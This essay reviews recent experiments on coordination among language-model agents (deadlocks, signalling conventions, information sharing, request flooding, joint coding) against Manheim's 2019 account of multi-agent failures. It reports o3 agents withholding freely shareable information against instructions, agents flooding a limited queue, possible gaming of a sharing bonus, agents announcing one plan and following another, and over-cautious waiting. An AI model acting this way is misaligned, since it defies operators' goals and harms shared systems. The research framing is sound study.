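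Random agents do well here because they rarely all do the same thing. Copies of one model with the same prompt and the same view of the table tend to reach for the fork on the same side, which causes the deadlock. The measure is somewhat harsh, since the run ends before any agent can put its fork back down.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several changes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that failed most often.

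| Change | Runs | Deadlocks | Group meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
| Advice to predict what the neighbours will do | 20 | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait sometimes before grabbing | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| Fixed grabbing order | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 30 | 10% | 1.11 |

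After one round of messages, an agent knows what its neighbours planned but not whether they will change their plans in response to its own. Three rounds give the agents time to agree on who goes first, although they did what they had announced only 76% of the time. Under the fixed order, even-numbered agents take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents take the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork, and the one who misses it waits without a fork, so the agents can never all hold one fork at once. The prompt containing this rule ended the deadlocks even though it left out the group goal. Stating the goal without a rule left the deadlock rate at 90%. However, the rule spread the meals less evenly than any other change in the table.

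The result for ten agents is less impressive than it looks, because a deadlock requires all ten to hold exactly one fork each, and a single exception prevents it. The deadlock rate for random play also fell, from 13% to zero.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari go too far in concluding that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines the outcome. Under the same protocol, the models' deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90%. When the agents took turns instead of acting at once, Gemini never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of runs because its agents kept waiting. Most of the remedies were tested only on Gemini, and zero deadlocks in 20 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

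Advising agents to predict their neighbours' moves worked well for Gemini, but the same prompt also suggested waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once, which may explain part of the effect. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, explain why prediction alone is unreliable between copies. An agent that expects its copy to take the red ball may switch to the blue one, but the copy has the same expectation and switches too. In their tests, agents predicted a partner's choice correctly more than 90% of the time when both had to pick the same target, but only about 30% of the time when they had to pick different ones.

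Randomness helps identical agents separate, but only up to a point. If N of them choose independently among K targets, the chance that they all choose different ones in a single step is at most

(1 − 1/K) · (1 − 2/K) · … · (1 − (N − 1)/K)

For two agents and two targets, this is one half. Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to give each agent a public role and have it work out from the task which share of the work belongs to that role. On their own benchmark, this had a success rate of 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for partner prediction. Role names alone were not enough. With randomness turned off, two agents labelled Leader and Follower never managed to divide the targets between them.

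The agents knew what the group wanted but had no convention for dividing the forks or the targets, so none of this involves a metric that departs from its goal.

### The same signal with opposite meanings

Copies of one model at least share habits. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied how separately developed agents work together without earlier contact. In their Cat and Dog game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also quit for a small reward.

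Removing the wall earns a certain 5. The light earns 10 if both players attach the same meaning to it, but nothing in the game says whether "on" means cat or dog. If Alice believes that Bob will guess, and that he will read the light as she intends with probability p, signalling is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This exceeds 5 only if p is above 75%. Without a convention, p is 50% and the signal is worth nothing.

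The models often signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, but chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, concluded that the natural convention was "on" for dog. Even copies of the same model did not always agree. When paired with itself, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 and GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50.

Newer models do not reliably do better. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but the later GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in 6% of trials at low reasoning effort and 11% at high effort. Claude Opus 5 rose from 0% to 74% as its reasoning effort increased, and Grok 4.5 from 26% to 49%. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, removed the wall over 95% of the time. GPT-5 mini did worse with more reasoning, because it more often imagined a convention that its partner would share.

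Signalling would make sense for a model that always used the same code and knew its partner was a copy. Gemini 3 Pro used a consistent code and could coordinate with itself. But when Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it nearly always turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light carried no information.

One proposed remedy is a short text of general principles that all developers would give to their agents. Under these principles, an agent should avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed. With this text, all 16 pairings of four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned a payoff of exactly 5 in every game, though each pairing played only five games. Worked examples of good coordination from other games did not have this effect.

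The principles can also make agents too cautious. In a similar game with ten rounds, partners have time to establish a code and then use it without penalty. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7, with failures in 4% and 16% of games. With them, the failures disappeared, but both models took the safe option every round and scored 50. In another game, two agents must cross a weak bridge without being on it at the same time. The principles raised Grok's failure rate from 14% to 30% because each agent waited for the other to go first, although a collapse is far worse than waiting.

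Since both players receive the same reward, Cat and Dog has no faulty metric either. The agents may not have noticed that they had no convention, or they may have reasoned badly about how a partner would read the light. Hayler and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate these explanations.

### Information that costs nothing to share

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) adds an individual metric, each agent's own revenue. Ten agents running on the same model start with different parts of a stock of 100 pieces of information. Each task needs four pieces, so an agent usually has to ask others for some of them. A public directory lists who has what. Sending a piece is free, and the sender keeps its own copy. An agent's revenue depends only on the tasks it completes, so sharing doesn't change it. But the instructions tell every agent to cooperate and maximize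 the revenue of the whole system.

A simple script completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting everything it needed, sending whatever others asked for and submitting finished tasks immediately. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many. Across all eight models, general capability hardly predicted how many tasks they completed.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange to try to separate unwillingness from inability. In one condition, software made all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer them. In another, software answered every request truthfully and the agents had to ask for the right pieces. They also tested two remedies: a prompt that spelled out the script's three steps, and a bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a task. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the script's 204, averaged over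 five runs.

| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Answers automated | Three-step prompt | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |

The o3 agents could evidently do the work when they received information, but they did not send enough of it. About 39% of their private notes contained language about withholding or bargaining, and in one note an agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, answered requests well but was poor at making them.

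The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling is weaker. Its result also collapsed when software made the requests, but only 0.1% of its notes contained such language. In the same condition, the share of ready tasks that its agents submitted fell from 95% to 61%. The number of requests may have distracted them from their own work. The remedies also don't fully match the diagnoses. GPT-5-mini looks unwilling in the automated tests, yet the three-step prompt helped it more than the bonus did.

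This is the controlled experiment that comes closest to Goodhart's law. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would be indifferent to sharing, and even a small bonus would give it a reason to share. o3's large improvement fits this explanation. But o3 earned nothing by withholding, and its notes suggest that it wrongly treated the exchange as a market. Its mistaken view of the other agents may therefore have mattered as much as the wrong metric.

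The bonus is itself a metric, and agents could have collected it by sending the same piece repeatedly. Yadav and colleagues prevented this by cancelling duplicates. A real organization that rewarded its agents for sharing would need a similar safeguard.

### Crowded queues and conflicting code

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) briefly describes an experiment that closely resembles Manheim's resource contention. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

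These requests are much like the bids in Manheim's model, since no agent would gain if all of them sent twice as many. The amount of waste is unknown because Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have handled without the excess requests.

Whether a metric went wrong depends on whom the agents served. If one operator wanted the whole system to run well, each agent's accepted jobs were a poor proxy for that goal. If every agent worked for a different person who cared only about their own jobs, each agent pursued what its user wanted, and the flood was a prisoner's dilemma.

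Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents agree on rules might prevent such failures, but expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and the model's inclination to collaborate. Its coding experiment partly supports this caution. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, with a forum and a shared code repository. For the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that made it into the shared code fell steeply as the groups grew. With 80 agents, these models proposed 876 and 980 changes and completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned those that did.

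Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files. The acceptance rate is a poor measure of teamwork because agents can raise it by avoiding joint work. This does not explain the older models' conflicts, which look more like a missing division of labour. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their separate lines of work. All the games were bad, and assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

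Messages are more useful when agents use them to settle who does what and when. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) placed teams of three in a survival game and scored ordinary tasks separately from tasks that need several agents. On the hardest setting, removing communication cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score from 17.5% of the maximum to 5.3%, while its score on ordinary tasks fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. About 41% of the model's messages assigned actions to teammates, and 36% dealt with timing.

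Models that played the game well did not always coordinate well. GPT-5.4 had the second-best score on ordinary tasks, at 11.8%, but scored only 4.2% on coordination, less than half the score of a much smaller Gemma model. Tessera and colleagues also tested six teams made up of different models. All six coordinated worse than their member models had on average in single-model teams, by 3.3 percentage points overall. Six teams is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if each model has its own habits, as in Cat and Dog.

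### How this compares with Manheim's remedies

In 2019, Manheim expected that designers could mitigate many multi-agent failures but not eliminate them. One approach was to limit how hard agents optimize. A quantilizer, for instance, picks at random from the best-rated actions instead of always taking the top one. Manheim thought such limits could prevent accidental overoptimization but would not stop failures that arise from interactions across the whole system.

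None of these studies tested a quantilizer, but their results with randomness suggest that it would be a partial remedy. Gemini's deadlocks ended when it was advised to wait now and then, though the group ate only half as much as it did with three rounds of messages. Yuan and colleagues found that more randomness sometimes separated agents that had to divide targets among themselves, but it hurt agents that had to choose the same target. For the job queue, a cap on requests would limit traffic more directly, removing most of it while leaving the agents' relative chances unchanged.

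Manheim also considered specifying goals better. The experiments give more reason than Manheim did to doubt that this would help, because the fork players and the Cat and Dog players already had the right goal. Gemini's agents needed to know which fork to take first, and they could not have learned that from a more precise description of the group's welfare. A better-specified goal could help in the job queue if the agents were counting only their own jobs. In the information game, the goal in the instructions was correct from the start, and spelling out the steps or changing the reward helped.

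Manheim considered human oversight already infeasible in many systems. The job queue illustrates why, since nobody can review 30 requests a second from each agent. People still helped before the runs began, by writing the grabbing order, the three-step prompt and the principles for Cat and Dog.

These written rules and the rounds of messages give agents explicit coordination or advance knowledge of one another, which Manheim's models leave out. Their success is not evidence against Manheim's pessimism about agents that have neither, but it suggests that designers should first ask whether their agents have to act without either. An organization that runs all the agents can write a rule itself, while separate developers would have to agree on one, which Hayler and colleagues assume they can do.

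Even then, a rule that solves one problem may be useless or harmful in another. The grabbing order doesn't establish what a light means, and the principles that made Cat and Dog safe halved the scores when partners had time to learn a code. These experiments also leave Manheim's warning that agents can exploit coordination mechanisms largely untested. Hasan and BusiReddyGari's message rounds, for example, worked among copies of one model that all had the same goal. An agent that wanted more than its share of the meals could announce one plan and follow another.
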